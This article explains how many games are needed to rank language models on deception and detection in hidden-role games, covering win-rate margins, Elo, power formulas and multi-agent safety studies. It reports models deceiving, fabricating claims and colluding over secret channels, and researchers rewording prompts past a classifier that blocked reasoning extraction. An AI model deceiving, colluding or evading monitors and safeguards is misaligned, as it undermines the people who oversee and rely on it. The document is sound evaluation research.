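# How many games are needed to rank language models on deception and detection

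## Hidden-role games and the statistics of comparing players

A hidden-role game, or social deduction game, is a game in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side and the others must find them by talking and voting. Examples include the party games Werewolf, Mafia and Blood on the Clocktower, and the video game Among Us. Researchers now rank large language models by having them play these games against one another in text. The results are noisy, since a good player can lose because of a teammate's foolish vote or a weak role. Anyone who ranks models this way has to decide how many games are enough and consider what could distort the ranking even with unlimited games.

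The rankings matter because people read them as evidence of which models can mislead others and which can catch a deceiver. Game Arena is a public platform, run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, on which models compete at games. When Werewolf was added, Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presented it as a test of whether a model can detect manipulation and a safe way to probe the model's own capacity to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games of Among Us with 18 models and gave each model a "deception Elo" for its play on the hidden side and a "detection Elo" for its play on the other. From these ratings, they got the impression that the newest models were improving at deception but not at detection, which would be bad for any plan to have one AI system monitor another. Researchers have also begun to use game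 results as a training signal. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), models learn hidden-role games from their wins and losses.

### One game of Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-player version. Two players are werewolves. The other six form the village: a seer, a doctor and four villagers with no special powers. Each werewolf knows who the other is, and everyone else knows only their own role.

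The game starts at night, when the doctor chooses another player to protect, but not the one protected the night before. The seer learns the role of one player of their choice. The werewolves then vote in turn on whom to kill, and if they disagree, nobody dies. In the morning, a moderator program announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors debate, speaking in turn for at most two rounds, and then vote in turn on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves and the moderator reveals their role, but a tie exiles nobody. Then the next night begins. The village wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number. Since the village starts with six players, two night kills and two votes that exile villagers are enough for the werewolves to win.

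Most of the deceiving and detecting happens in the debate. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), an earlier Google study with the same eight roles, describes a day on which the seer, Ginger, announced that Derek was a werewolf. Derek, who was one, claimed a role he didn't have and made an accusation of his own. The researchers polled the players after each speech, without letting the poll affect the game, to track how opinions changed. Derek's defence made one villager suspicious of him, but the doctor kept suspecting Ginger until another player, Tyler, supported her and pointed to Derek's behaviour. Derek lied outright, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso use "deception" more broadly, for any statement or action meant to mislead, whether true or false. By that definition, a werewolf who quietly votes with the crowd to avoid notice is also deceiving.

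The scoreboard records only one result for each side and none of this detail. The doctor in that debate gets the same result as Ginger and Tyler, regardless of who did the persuading.

The opposing side can also decide a result. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single day on which a mafioso, a detective and one ordinary villager are left. In one transcript, GPT-5 Mini plays both the mafioso and the detective, and Claude Sonnet 4 plays the villager. The detective truthfully names the mafioso at once. The villager says she is leaning towards believing the detective, but then votes against the detective. The mafioso wins, so the same game gives GPT-5 Mini both a win and a loss. The mafioso had defended himself by calling the accusation suspiciously convenient, and nearly every model tries a similar counter-accusation in that position. Across the whole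 experiment, villagers played by Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.6% of the time, which is about chance, against 85.7% for Grok 3 Mini. A model playing the mafioso will therefore seem better at deception if it is matched with the weaker villager.

Some roles also affect the result far more than others. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games in which the villagers exchanged no information, and the village won 1.2% of them. When they made the simulated seer announce every werewolf it found, and made the villagers believe it, the village won every game. Real play lies somewhere between, but a model that draws the seer has much more influence on the result than one that draws a plain villager. In Among Us, crewmates can win by completing their tasks without identifying an impostor, so a detection Elo based on wins partly measures how diligently a model completes tasks.

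### Which models sit at the table

How much a win reveals about a model depends on who fills the other seats. At a mixed table, different models fill the seats of one side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran their Werewolf tournament this way, and so did Golechha and Garriga-Alonso in their 2,054 games. A mixed table measures how much a model helps a side when other members of the pool, the set of models in the tournament, fill the rest of it. Agents from different companies might meet in a similar way in practice. The drawback is a weak signal, because a model in one of six village seats has only a small effect on the result, and its teammates' mistakes all count against it.

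In other tournaments, copies of model A play all the werewolves and copies of model B play the whole village. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) uses this format for its six hidden-role games and has each pair of models play both sides equally often. The format shows which model's team wins, and a model's skill counts in every seat on its side, but it does not show how well the model plays with unfamiliar teammates. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) gives a reason for caution from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where trained agents that scored well with familiar partners did much worse with new ones.

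Self-play, in which one model fills every seat, tests the game rather than the model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games for each set of rules. Under the standard rules the village won 73.4% of games, because the seer could reveal itself at once and survive under the doctor's permanent protection. After they banned repeated protection, rotated the speaking order and let ties pass without a death, among other changes, the village won 56.7%. Self-play cannot rank models because the same model plays both sides. A model that lies and detects very well could produce the same 50% village win rate as one that does both badly.

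He and colleagues state that a model's score depends on whom it plays, a limit that all three formats share. A deception score measures a model's strength on the hidden side against the detectors in that pool, and a detection score measures its strength against the pool's deceivers.

### Win rates and their margins

The basic unit of evidence is the game, which runs from the dealing of roles to a win for one side (some papers call it an episode). The simplest measure is the win rate, wins divided by games. A model that wins 6 games out of 10 has a win rate of 60%, which is an estimate of its true rate, the share it would win if it played the same set-up forever. Another ten games would probably give a different estimate.

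The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the true rate by chance. For results that are either a win or a loss, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of independent games. With 6 wins in 10, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate and is designed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For these ten games, it runs from roughly 30% to 90%, though the formula is only approximate for so few games. Bailis and colleagues played ten games for each pair of models, five with each model as the werewolves, and they acknowledge that this number limits what their results can show.

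Five hundred games narrow the interval to plus or minus 4.4 points, because the standard error at a win rate of one half is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. The self-play test had a similar margin, with a village win rate of 56.7%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Since that interval starts at 52.4%, the rules that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adopted as balanced still favour the village somewhat, at least with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in every seat. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it from 4.4 points to 2.2 takes four times as many games, or 2,000.

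Comparing two win rates takes more games than estimating one, because both rates carry error. Before settling on their final rules, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried forbidding only the doctor's self-protection. The village's win rate went from 73.4% to 72.4%, a change they call negligible. With 500 games under each set of rules, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 4.5. The ban may well make no difference, but 500 games per set of rules are too few to establish that. The full set of changes lowered the win rate to 56.7%, a fall of nearly 17 points, which is well beyond what chance would explain.

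Power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a difference of a given size. If two models have true win rates of 50% and 60% against the same opponents and each plays 100 games, the power is about 30%, so about 70% of such studies would miss the difference. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For 100 games per model, it is about 20 percentage points. Researchers can also use standard formulas to calculate how many games they need to detect a given difference.

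Many leaderboards replace the win rate with Elo points, a scale from chess on which only the gap between two ratings counts. If model A has rating R(A) and model B has R(B), the expected win rate of A is

1/(1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

Rating systems use several methods to estimate players' ratings from recorded results. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. In the Werewolf tournament on Game Arena, the best of eight models led the worst by 151 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 70%.

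Ratings of this kind have no error formula as simple as the one for a win rate, so researchers use the bootstrap. They redraw the recorded games at random, with replacement, until they have as many as before, recompute the ratings, and repeat. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did this 1,000 times with 31,472 games and took the middle 95% of each model's ratings as its interval. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a rating of 124 points (interval 116 to 132) and GPT-5.2 had 122 (115 to 130), so more than 31,000 games were not enough to establish which of the two ranks higher.

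Researchers should resample whole games rather than individual players, because players in one game share its result. If one model fills all six village seats for 500 games, there are 500 independent results. Counting each seat separately gives 3,000 results and a margin of error of 1.8 points, when the correct margin is 4.4. Miller found the same problem on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the grouping.

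### Chance error and bias

The arithmetic so far covers only chance error, which comes from the luck of the particular games and shrinks as more games are played. Bias is error that shifts results in the same direction however many games are played, and a standard confidence interval does not include it.

Costa and Vicente measured one source of bias directly, finding that detectives gained 7.1 percentage points when they spoke last. If a tournament's schedule always let one model's detectives speak last, the standard error after 50 games would also be about 7 points, similar in size to the bias. After 5,000 games the standard error would fall to 0.7 points, but the narrower confidence interval would be centered about 7 points too high. Random seating would fix this, because every model would get the advantage about equally often and its effect would average out. Players' names should also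 be assigned at random, since in the same experiments a player called Bob did 2.2 points better than one called Diana.

Shuffling does not remove every bias. *MINDGAMES*, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, included a six-player form of Mafia, and about half of the 882 games in its final stage contained at least one invalid move. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), the top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended play. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a normal game, which left little time for deception. The organisers concluded that these rankings largely reflected how well agents survived other agents' failures. Playing ten times as many games among the same agents would have produced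 the same ranking with narrower intervals.

Whether such an effect counts as bias depends on the question. Surviving other agents' blunders is part of what determines which agent wins in that pool, but wins may be the wrong thing to count if the question is which model deceives best. Mirakhor had 21 models play more than 8,700 games of Among Us and asked the players at fixed points what they believed, to measure deception separately from winning. Ratings based on wins had a correlation of 0.81 with detection (1 would be perfect agreement), but on the hidden side their correlation with deception was only 0.22. With only about 20 models, the lower figure is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.6. But Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that deception rarely improved the hidden players' win rate in 1,100 games of Among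 Us. Those players mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies.

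## How many games current rankings and safety evaluations rest on

Bailis and colleagues were the first to rank language models through Werewolf, in a 2024 tournament of only 100 games. Three Gemini models played one another, three GPT models did the same, and the best model of each family met in a final. Each pairing played ten games, and each model also played five games against itself. Any comparison of Gemini Flash with GPT-4o depends on the ten games of the final, because those were the only games between a Gemini model and a GPT model.

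The self-play games tested whether the rules favoured either side. Five of the six models produced village win rates between 40% and 60%, or two to three wins in five games. If the village's true win rate were 75%, a model would still get two or three wins about a third of the time. One model's result is therefore weak evidence of balance, and the claim that the rules are balanced depends on five models having similar results.

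Foaster, whose online Werewolf benchmark extends this design, also played ten games per pair. It used seven models in six-player games that start with the players electing a mayor. Two newer rankings use Blood on the Clocktower, a more intricate game in which every player has a special role. The good team has to execute the Demon, who leads the evil team, before the Demon's nightly kills wipe them out. Patel (2026) ran 386 games of it in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard, had played 1,322 games by May 2026. It uses mirrored games, in which two models play a game, then swap sides and play again.

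The largest tournament has more than 300 times as many games as the first. Some of the tournaments use Bradley-Terry or TrueSkill, which, like Elo, estimate strength from wins and losses.

| Tournament | Game | Models | Who fills the seats | Games in all | Games per pair | Games per model | Rating method | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailis and colleagues | Werewolf, 8 players | 6 | One model per side | 100 | 10, within a family | 25, or 35 for finalists | Win rate | No |
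| Foaster | Werewolf, 6 players | 7 | One model per side | 210 | 10 | 60 | Elo, overall and by side | No |
| He and colleagues (SocialGym) | Six hidden-role games, 4 to 6 players | 10 | One model per side | 270 for each hidden-role game; 4,588 over all 22 games | 6 | 54 for each hidden-role game | Bradley-Terry | Yes, bootstrap |
| *MINDGAMES*, final stage | Mafia, 6 players | 55 agents | Mixed table | 882 | Not fixed | At least 50 to qualify; about 96 on average | TrueSkill | Not beside the winners' scores |
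| Costa and Vicente | Mini-Mafia, 4 players | 10 | One model in at least two of three roles | 14,000 | 100 per combination of models and roles | About 2,700 on average | Bayesian fit of three scores per model | Yes |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues (Game Arena) | Werewolf, 8 players | 8 | Mixed table | 31,472 | Not fixed | One seat per game on average | Meta-game rating, with Elo as a check | Yes, bootstrap |
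| Patel | Blood on the Clocktower | Not given in the text | One model per side | 386 | Not given in the text | Not given in the text | Elo | None in the text |
| Clocktower Radio | Blood on the Clocktower, 8 players | 25 entries | One model per side, mirrored | 1,322 | Not fixed | 50 to 192 | Bradley-Terry | Yes, ±46 to ±141 points |

### From total games to evidence for one score

The total number of games is a poor guide to the evidence behind a single score. He and colleagues' 4,588 games cover 22 kinds of game, only six of which have hidden roles. In each hidden-role game, a model plays each of nine opponents six times, three times on each side. Its deception and detection scores in that game are therefore based on 27 games each. After 27 games, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

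Whether 27 games are enough to rank two models depends on the gap between their ratings. One of the six games is The Resistance, in which hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions. On the side that has to find the spies, GPT-5-mini is rated 1,296 and Qwen2.5-3B 603. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 98%, and detecting it doesn't take hundreds of games. As spies, the same two models are rated 1,076 and 1,050, which corresponds to 54%, and 27 games each are far too few to show which is the better spy.

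The Mafia competition in *MINDGAMES* required agents to play at least 50 games to qualify. Its 55 agents averaged about 96 games each, since 882 games with six seats give 5,292 places. After 50 games, a win rate near one half still has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, before allowing for the invalid moves that distorted this ranking. Costa and Vicente played 100 games for each of 140 combinations of models, which gives a margin of about 10 points for a single combination. They gain precision by pooling all 14,000 games to estimate only 30 quantities, because their formula describes each model with three numbers. That added precision depends on the formula being accurate.

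Tournaments also count games in different units. A "match" on Clocktower Radio is two games, so its leader, Kimi K2.6, has played 68 games in 34 matches, 34 on each side. In Game Arena's Werewolf tournament, a model fills about one of the eight seats per game. Two of those seats are werewolves, so each model has played a werewolf roughly 7,900 times. Because different models share the table, each of these games reveals less about a model than a game in which it controls the whole side.

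Clocktower Radio prints a 95% margin beside every rating. The leader's advantage over each of the entries in second to eighth place is within the margin of error for the difference. Kimi K2.6 leads with 1,747 points, plus or minus 105, and Claude Opus 4.6 is eighth with 1,636, plus or minus 77. The difference is 111 points, and its margin is about 130 if the two errors are independent. Mistral Small 4, in last place, is 556 points behind the leader, a gap too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

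The number of matches explains only part of these margins. Kimi K2.5 has a margin of 58 points after 90 matches, while GPT-5.4 has a margin of 55 points after 58 matches. The choice of opponents probably accounts for some of the difference, since matches against opponents that a model nearly always beats provide little information about its rating.

### Small counts and large gaps

The number of games needed to rank models depends on the game and on the models. In a chess tournament run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each pair of 11 models played 40 games, or 2,200 in all. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with an Elo rating of 1,297 (interval 1,205 to 1,405) and o3 came third with 1,009 (928 to 1,107), so their intervals do not overlap. In Werewolf, second and third place could not be separated after more than 31,000 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore have a point about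 Werewolf when they criticise game benchmarks that report only a few thousand interactions, a number they consider far too low for high-variance games.

The difference comes from the spread of the ratings. The chess ratings span 1,325 points from best to worst, while the Werewolf ratings span 151. Chess has no hidden roles or teammates, and some of these models play it very badly. Poker on the same platform is closer to Werewolf. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, but the intervals of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still overlap.

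A small number of games therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong. Patel reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, by about 430 Elo points, which corresponds to a 92% win rate. If two models had played only 20 games and one had won 18, the Wilson interval for its win rate, a confidence interval suited to small samples and extreme rates, would run from 70% to 97%. That is enough to show which model is stronger, but it leaves the size of the gap very uncertain, from about 150 Elo points to more than 600.

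Patel's main claim, that models have become much better at the game within a year, depends only on the large gap. But without intervals, a reader can't tell whether the order of models with similar ratings reflects real differences. Counting games can show that a study had little chance of detecting a small difference, but checking whether its ranking would hold up requires resampling the recorded games or playing new ones.

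### What a game costs

Patel spent about $20,000 on model API fees to build the benchmark and play its 386 games. Each game cost less than $52 on average, because some of the money went into development. Halving the margins of error would take about 1,540 games and cost up to $80,000 at that rate. A tournament as large as Game Arena's would cost up to $1.6 million, though a game of Werewolf should be cheaper than one of Blood on the Clocktower.

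Foaster describes even its simple six-player set-up as costly in tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, and hopes for more credits to run a larger tournament. The logs of the shorter Mafia games in *MINDGAMES* contain about 17,000 tokens per game. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of Among Us played inside Minecraft by models that can process images, reports that the cost per match is roughly proportional to the number of agents.

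Researchers can run more games by making each one shorter. Costa and Vicente designed a single-day version of Mafia, which makes 100 games per combination manageable. This version is less realistic, because a mafioso only has to survive one debate and never has to keep a story consistent over several days.

### Runs in multi-agent safety studies

Safety studies that use hidden-role games are often larger than the leaderboards. The Among Us studies by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, by Mirakhor, and by Milkowski range from 1,100 games to more than 8,700. Milkowski's is the smallest, with 100 games for each line-up, such as three crewmates against one impostor.

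In many other studies, researchers give no agent a deceptive role and watch what the agents do. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth most to an agent alone in the room, and the fourth is a death room. Only one agent knows which room is deadly, and it can warn the others, mislead them or keep quiet. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams of agents with a single agent on tasks where safety conflicts with a business goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users but share one resource, such as a clinic's calendar. The last two studies are not mainly about deception, though Paliskara and colleagues saw agents fabricate claims.

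Several studies examine collusion. *More than Independent* (2026) measures it among up to 128 copies of a model, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) among different models that set prices in a market. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether it continues after the reward for it is gone or a partner is replaced. *Colosseum* (2026) gives two agents in a cooperative group a secret channel and compares the result with a run in which all agents talk in public. *AVCORP* (2026) tests detection by having models read recorded games and name the deceivers.

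| Study | What it compares | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Deception by eight models | 392, of which 49 for each informed model |
| *More than Independent* | Collusion among copies of a model | 100; 50 for swarms of 128 copies and for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Teams and single agents, five models | About 30 per model and set-up |
| *AVCORP* | Detection of deceivers | 25 recorded games |
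| Paliskara and colleagues | Teams and single agents, up to five models | Usually 20 per scenario and set-up, over 77 scenarios |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Price collusion in different mixes of models | 20, in two batches of ten |
| *Sticky Collusion* | Persistence of collusion in three models | 15 collusion histories per model |
| *Colosseum* | Collusion with and without a secret channel | 5 random seeds; 10 seeds with two runs each for one result |

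Most conditions in these studies have between 15 and 100 runs, though some have only five. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 15 runs and about 10 with 100. Large effects will show up in samples of this size, but many moderate ones will not.

Casey and colleagues found differences between models that were large enough to detect with their sample. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its 49 runs as the informed agent (interval 2% to 17%), while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run (lower bound 93%). Their measure is also less noisy than a win in Werewolf, because it records what one model says and does, regardless of how teammates vote, and because every model faced the same mix of other models. However, the 49 runs can't rank the three models that deceived every time. More runs also wouldn't correct errors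 in the labels, which came from a panel of three language models. In a sample of 24 runs, human annotators agreed with the panel's broad verdict 91% of the time on average.

*Colosseum* provides good evidence of collusion across its set of models only when the agents were told to collude. The study counts any advantage above zero from the secret channel as collusion, and 11 of 19 models (57.89%) met that threshold without being prompted to collude. If the channel had made no difference, random variation would still have put about half the models above zero, and at least 11 of the 19 about a third of the time. When the agents were told to collude, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage, and chance alone would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time.

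The design of a game can also rest on a small sample. Before its main experiments, *Lies We Can See* tested two impostors against three crew sizes, with five matches each. The impostors won all five matches against four crewmates, four of five against five crewmates, and two of five against six. The study judged six crewmates the most balanced and used that number in all later games. But the Wilson intervals for the impostors' win rate are 38% to 96% with five crewmates and 12% to 77% with six, so either version could be the more balanced one.

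The choice of independent unit matters as much here as in Werewolf. In *More than Independent*, a game among 64 copies contains 128 chances to collude, so 100 games contain 12,800. The study uses the rate per chance because larger groups would otherwise look more collusive just from having more chances. The sample size for the margin of error is still 100 games. *Sticky Collusion* accounts for this well by bootstrapping whole histories, which keeps the runs from each history together. It has only 15 histories per model, so at least 12 must change in the same direction for its significance test to reach the usual 5% threshold.

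Paliskara and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios in which researchers' agents share a computing budget. The default is 20 runs per scenario, or 500 for each model and set-up. Some comparisons have far fewer. For example, one remedy for failing teams, a team leader who announces which job to drop, had five runs in each of three scenarios. The confidence intervals account for random variation between runs, but not for how much the results might change with 25 other scenarios.

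Srinivasan and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on the choice of task. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points below a single agent, the widest gap of the five models. On the second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model had the narrowest gap, at 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this reversal, since each figure is based on about 30 runs.

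The choice of definition can change results about as much as chance can. *Who Leads and Who Collects* counts how many of 20 runs settle on stable prices. Changing the definition of "stable" shifts that count by up to four runs in some conditions, or 20 percentage points, while the margin of error for 20 runs is about 22 points. The main contrast, between markets with and without a GPT model, holds under every definition tried. The study also compares its two batches of ten runs, collected on consecutive days, because a provider could have changed a model overnight. This comparison would reveal a large change but could easily miss a modest one because the batches are so small.

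*AVCORP* had all its models judge the same 25 games, which sensibly kept the difficulty equal but made each game worth 4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to continue in 16 of the games from the second round on, because Anthropic's system had classified the requests as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. No sample size calculation would have predicted these refusals. After the researchers reworded seven phrases in the instructions, the model answered every round. If they had scored the refusals as wrong answers, one of the strongest models available would have seemed very poor at detecting lies.

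## Calculating the number of games from sampling theory

Researchers can calculate how many games a comparison needs before running any. They have to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false alarm (usually 5%) and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size (usually 80%). The size of the difference matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of games.

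### Two models against the same opponents

Suppose models A and B each play n games against the same opponents, and their true win rates differ by d. If a model's true win rate is p, its observed win rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.25/n when p is near one half. The variances of two independent estimates add up, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, about √(0.5/n).

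At the 5% significance level, a difference counts as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equal models would show a gap that large in 5% of studies. It isn't enough to choose n so that d equals 1.96 standard errors, because the observed gap would then fall below the threshold half the time, giving a power of only 50%. For 80% power, d has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So

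d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5/n)

and therefore

n = 2.80² × 0.5/d² ≈ 3.92/d²

This is the number of games for each model, with d written as a fraction. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points takes about 100 games, 10 points about 390, 5 points about 1,570 and 2 points about 9,800. Raising the power to 90% adds about a third to these numbers.

Published sample-size calculations for other language-model experiments agree with the short formula. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used standard software to plan a comparison of 50% with 57% and calculated that it needed 796 responses per condition; the short formula gives 801. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 393 per group for a Cohen's h of 0.20. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, and 0.20 is about 10 percentage points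 when the proportions are near 50%.

Some rankings are based on far fewer games than the formula requires. As spies in The Resistance, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B are 26 Elo points apart in He and colleagues' ranking, or about 3.7 percentage points in win rate. Detecting that gap would take about 2,800 games per model instead of 27.

Win rates far from one half have a smaller variance, so comparing 80% with 90% takes only 196 games per model. However, the same difference in skill also changes an extreme win rate less, so it can take more games to detect. A 70-point Elo lead raises a win rate from 50% to 60%, which takes about 385 games per model to detect, but it raises a 90% win rate only to 93%, which takes about 1,260.

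### Two models against each other

When A plays B directly, researchers have only one win rate to estimate, and they compare it with 50%, a fixed number with no sampling error. The standard error is √(0.25/n), so

n = 2.80² × 0.25/d² ≈ 1.96/d²

where d is now the distance of A's true win rate from 50%. (The 1.96 matches the number of standard errors above only by coincidence.) A true win rate of 70% takes 49 games to detect, 60% takes 196 and 55% takes 785. At Patel's average of just under $52 for a game of Blood on the Clocktower, the last figure would cost up to $41,000 for a single pair of models.

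A win rate p corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). Win rates of 70%, 60% and 55% therefore correspond to leads of 147, 70 and 35 points. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%, and detecting it would take about 237,000 games.

Comparing two models takes fewer games when they play each other than when each plays a shared opponent. If A leads B by 70 Elo points, an opponent rated halfway between them would lose 55% of its games against A and 45% of its games against B. Detecting that gap of 10 percentage points takes 392 games for each model, or 784 in all, compared with 196 games between A and B. But the direct result applies only to that pairing, and A and B must play each side equally often. Otherwise, an advantage of the village over the werewolves would look like a difference in skill.

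Bailis and colleagues and Foaster both played ten games per pair. If A wins seven of them, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives 42% to 98%. For nine wins, it gives an impossible upper limit of 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true win rate that a test at the 5% level would not reject, and it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. With p as the observed rate and z = 1.96, its limits are

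(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

For seven wins in ten, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. On the Elo scale, A could be anywhere from 73 points weaker than B to 367 points stronger. If the models were equal, A would still win seven or more games 17% of the time.

In a ten-game match, model A must win at least nine games for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If its true win rate is 70%, it will do so only 15% of the time. Its observed win rate will then be at least 90%, which exaggerates its lead. Small studies that report only their significant results will tend to overstate differences between models.

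### Seats, pairs and the difference between two skills

These figures count only games in which the model plays the role being measured. In eight-player Werewolf with two werewolves, a model in one random seat is a werewolf in a quarter of its games, so a deception score needs four times as many games. For a 10-point gap, each model needs about 1,570 games instead of 392. A detection score needs about 520, because the model is on the village side in three-quarters of its games.

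At a mixed table, the model also shares its side with other players. If both werewolves contribute equally to their side's chances, replacing one of them with a better deceiver raises the win rate by half as much as replacing both. A 10-point gap then becomes a 5-point gap, and the number of games needed quadruples again, to about 6,280.

A leaderboard of eight models also involves 28 pairwise comparisons. If all eight models were equally good and each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tournament would produce 1.4 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm at or below 5%. For 28 pairs, this lowers each test's significance level to 0.18% and raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.12 standard errors. The squared sum in the formula rises from 2.80² = 7.85 to 3.97² = 15.7, which roughly doubles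 the number of games needed.

*Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, a paper on clinical trials, recommends Bonferroni for planning because the less strict Hochberg and Hommel methods depend on the data. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide for animal experiments, advises researchers to limit the number of comparisons in advance. If seven new models are compared only with one reference model, the correction multiplies the number of games by 1.6 instead of 2.

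*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* did not correct for multiple comparisons, because it tested its main hypothesis with a single pooled test and treated its comparisons of individual models as exploratory. That is reasonable for a study with one main question, but it is a poor reason to skip the correction on a leaderboard, where readers will compare any two models they like.

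Some claims combine deception and detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's impression that new models are improving at deception but not at detection is one of them. To test such a claim for two models, researchers have to ask whether A's lead over B is larger in deceiving than in detecting:

(A deceiving − B deceiving) − (A detecting − B detecting)

This difference of differences combines four win rates, one for each combination of model and side (a cell). Each win rate has a variance of 0.25/n, so the variance of the result is 1/n, twice that of a simple comparison. Each cell therefore needs 7.85/d² games, or 785 for a 10-point difference. Because there are also four cells instead of two, the total number of games is four times that of a simple comparison.

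The difference between two leads is also often smaller than the leads themselves. If A is 10 points better than B at deceiving and 5 points better at detecting, the leads differ by only 5 points, so each cell needs 3,140 games.

The table gives the number of games for 80% power. The Elo leads are those that correspond to the head-to-head results.

| True gap in win rate | Elo lead | Head-to-head games | Games per model, same opponents | The same, corrected for 28 pairs | Games per model for a deception score, random seat of eight | The same, corrected for 28 pairs | Games per cell for a difference between two leads |
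|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 147 | 49 | 98 | 197 | 392 | 786 | 196 |
| 10 points | 70 | 196 | 392 | 786 | 1,570 | 3,150 | 785 |
| 5 points | 35 | 785 | 1,570 | 3,150 | 6,280 | 12,600 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | 14 | 4,910 | 9,810 | 19,700 | 39,200 | 78,600 | 19,600 |

The multipliers can't always be multiplied together, because with random seats a model collects detection results three times as fast as deception results. At these unequal rates, detecting a 10-point difference between two leads takes about 2,090 games per model, or 4,190 with the correction for 28 pairs. A tournament as large as Game Arena's, with 31,472 games and eight models, could detect a difference of just under 4 points. But this is a difference in the win rates of mixed sides, which even a large difference in one player's skill may change by only a few points.

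### Players who share a game

The formulas require independent observations, but players in one game hear the same speeches, react to one another and share a result. The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if players in the same game are no more alike than players in different games, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction to AI safety tests:

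design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With ten observations per group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 53% of the number of observations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider.

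Six villagers always win or lose together, so ρ for wins and losses is 1 and the design effect is 6.

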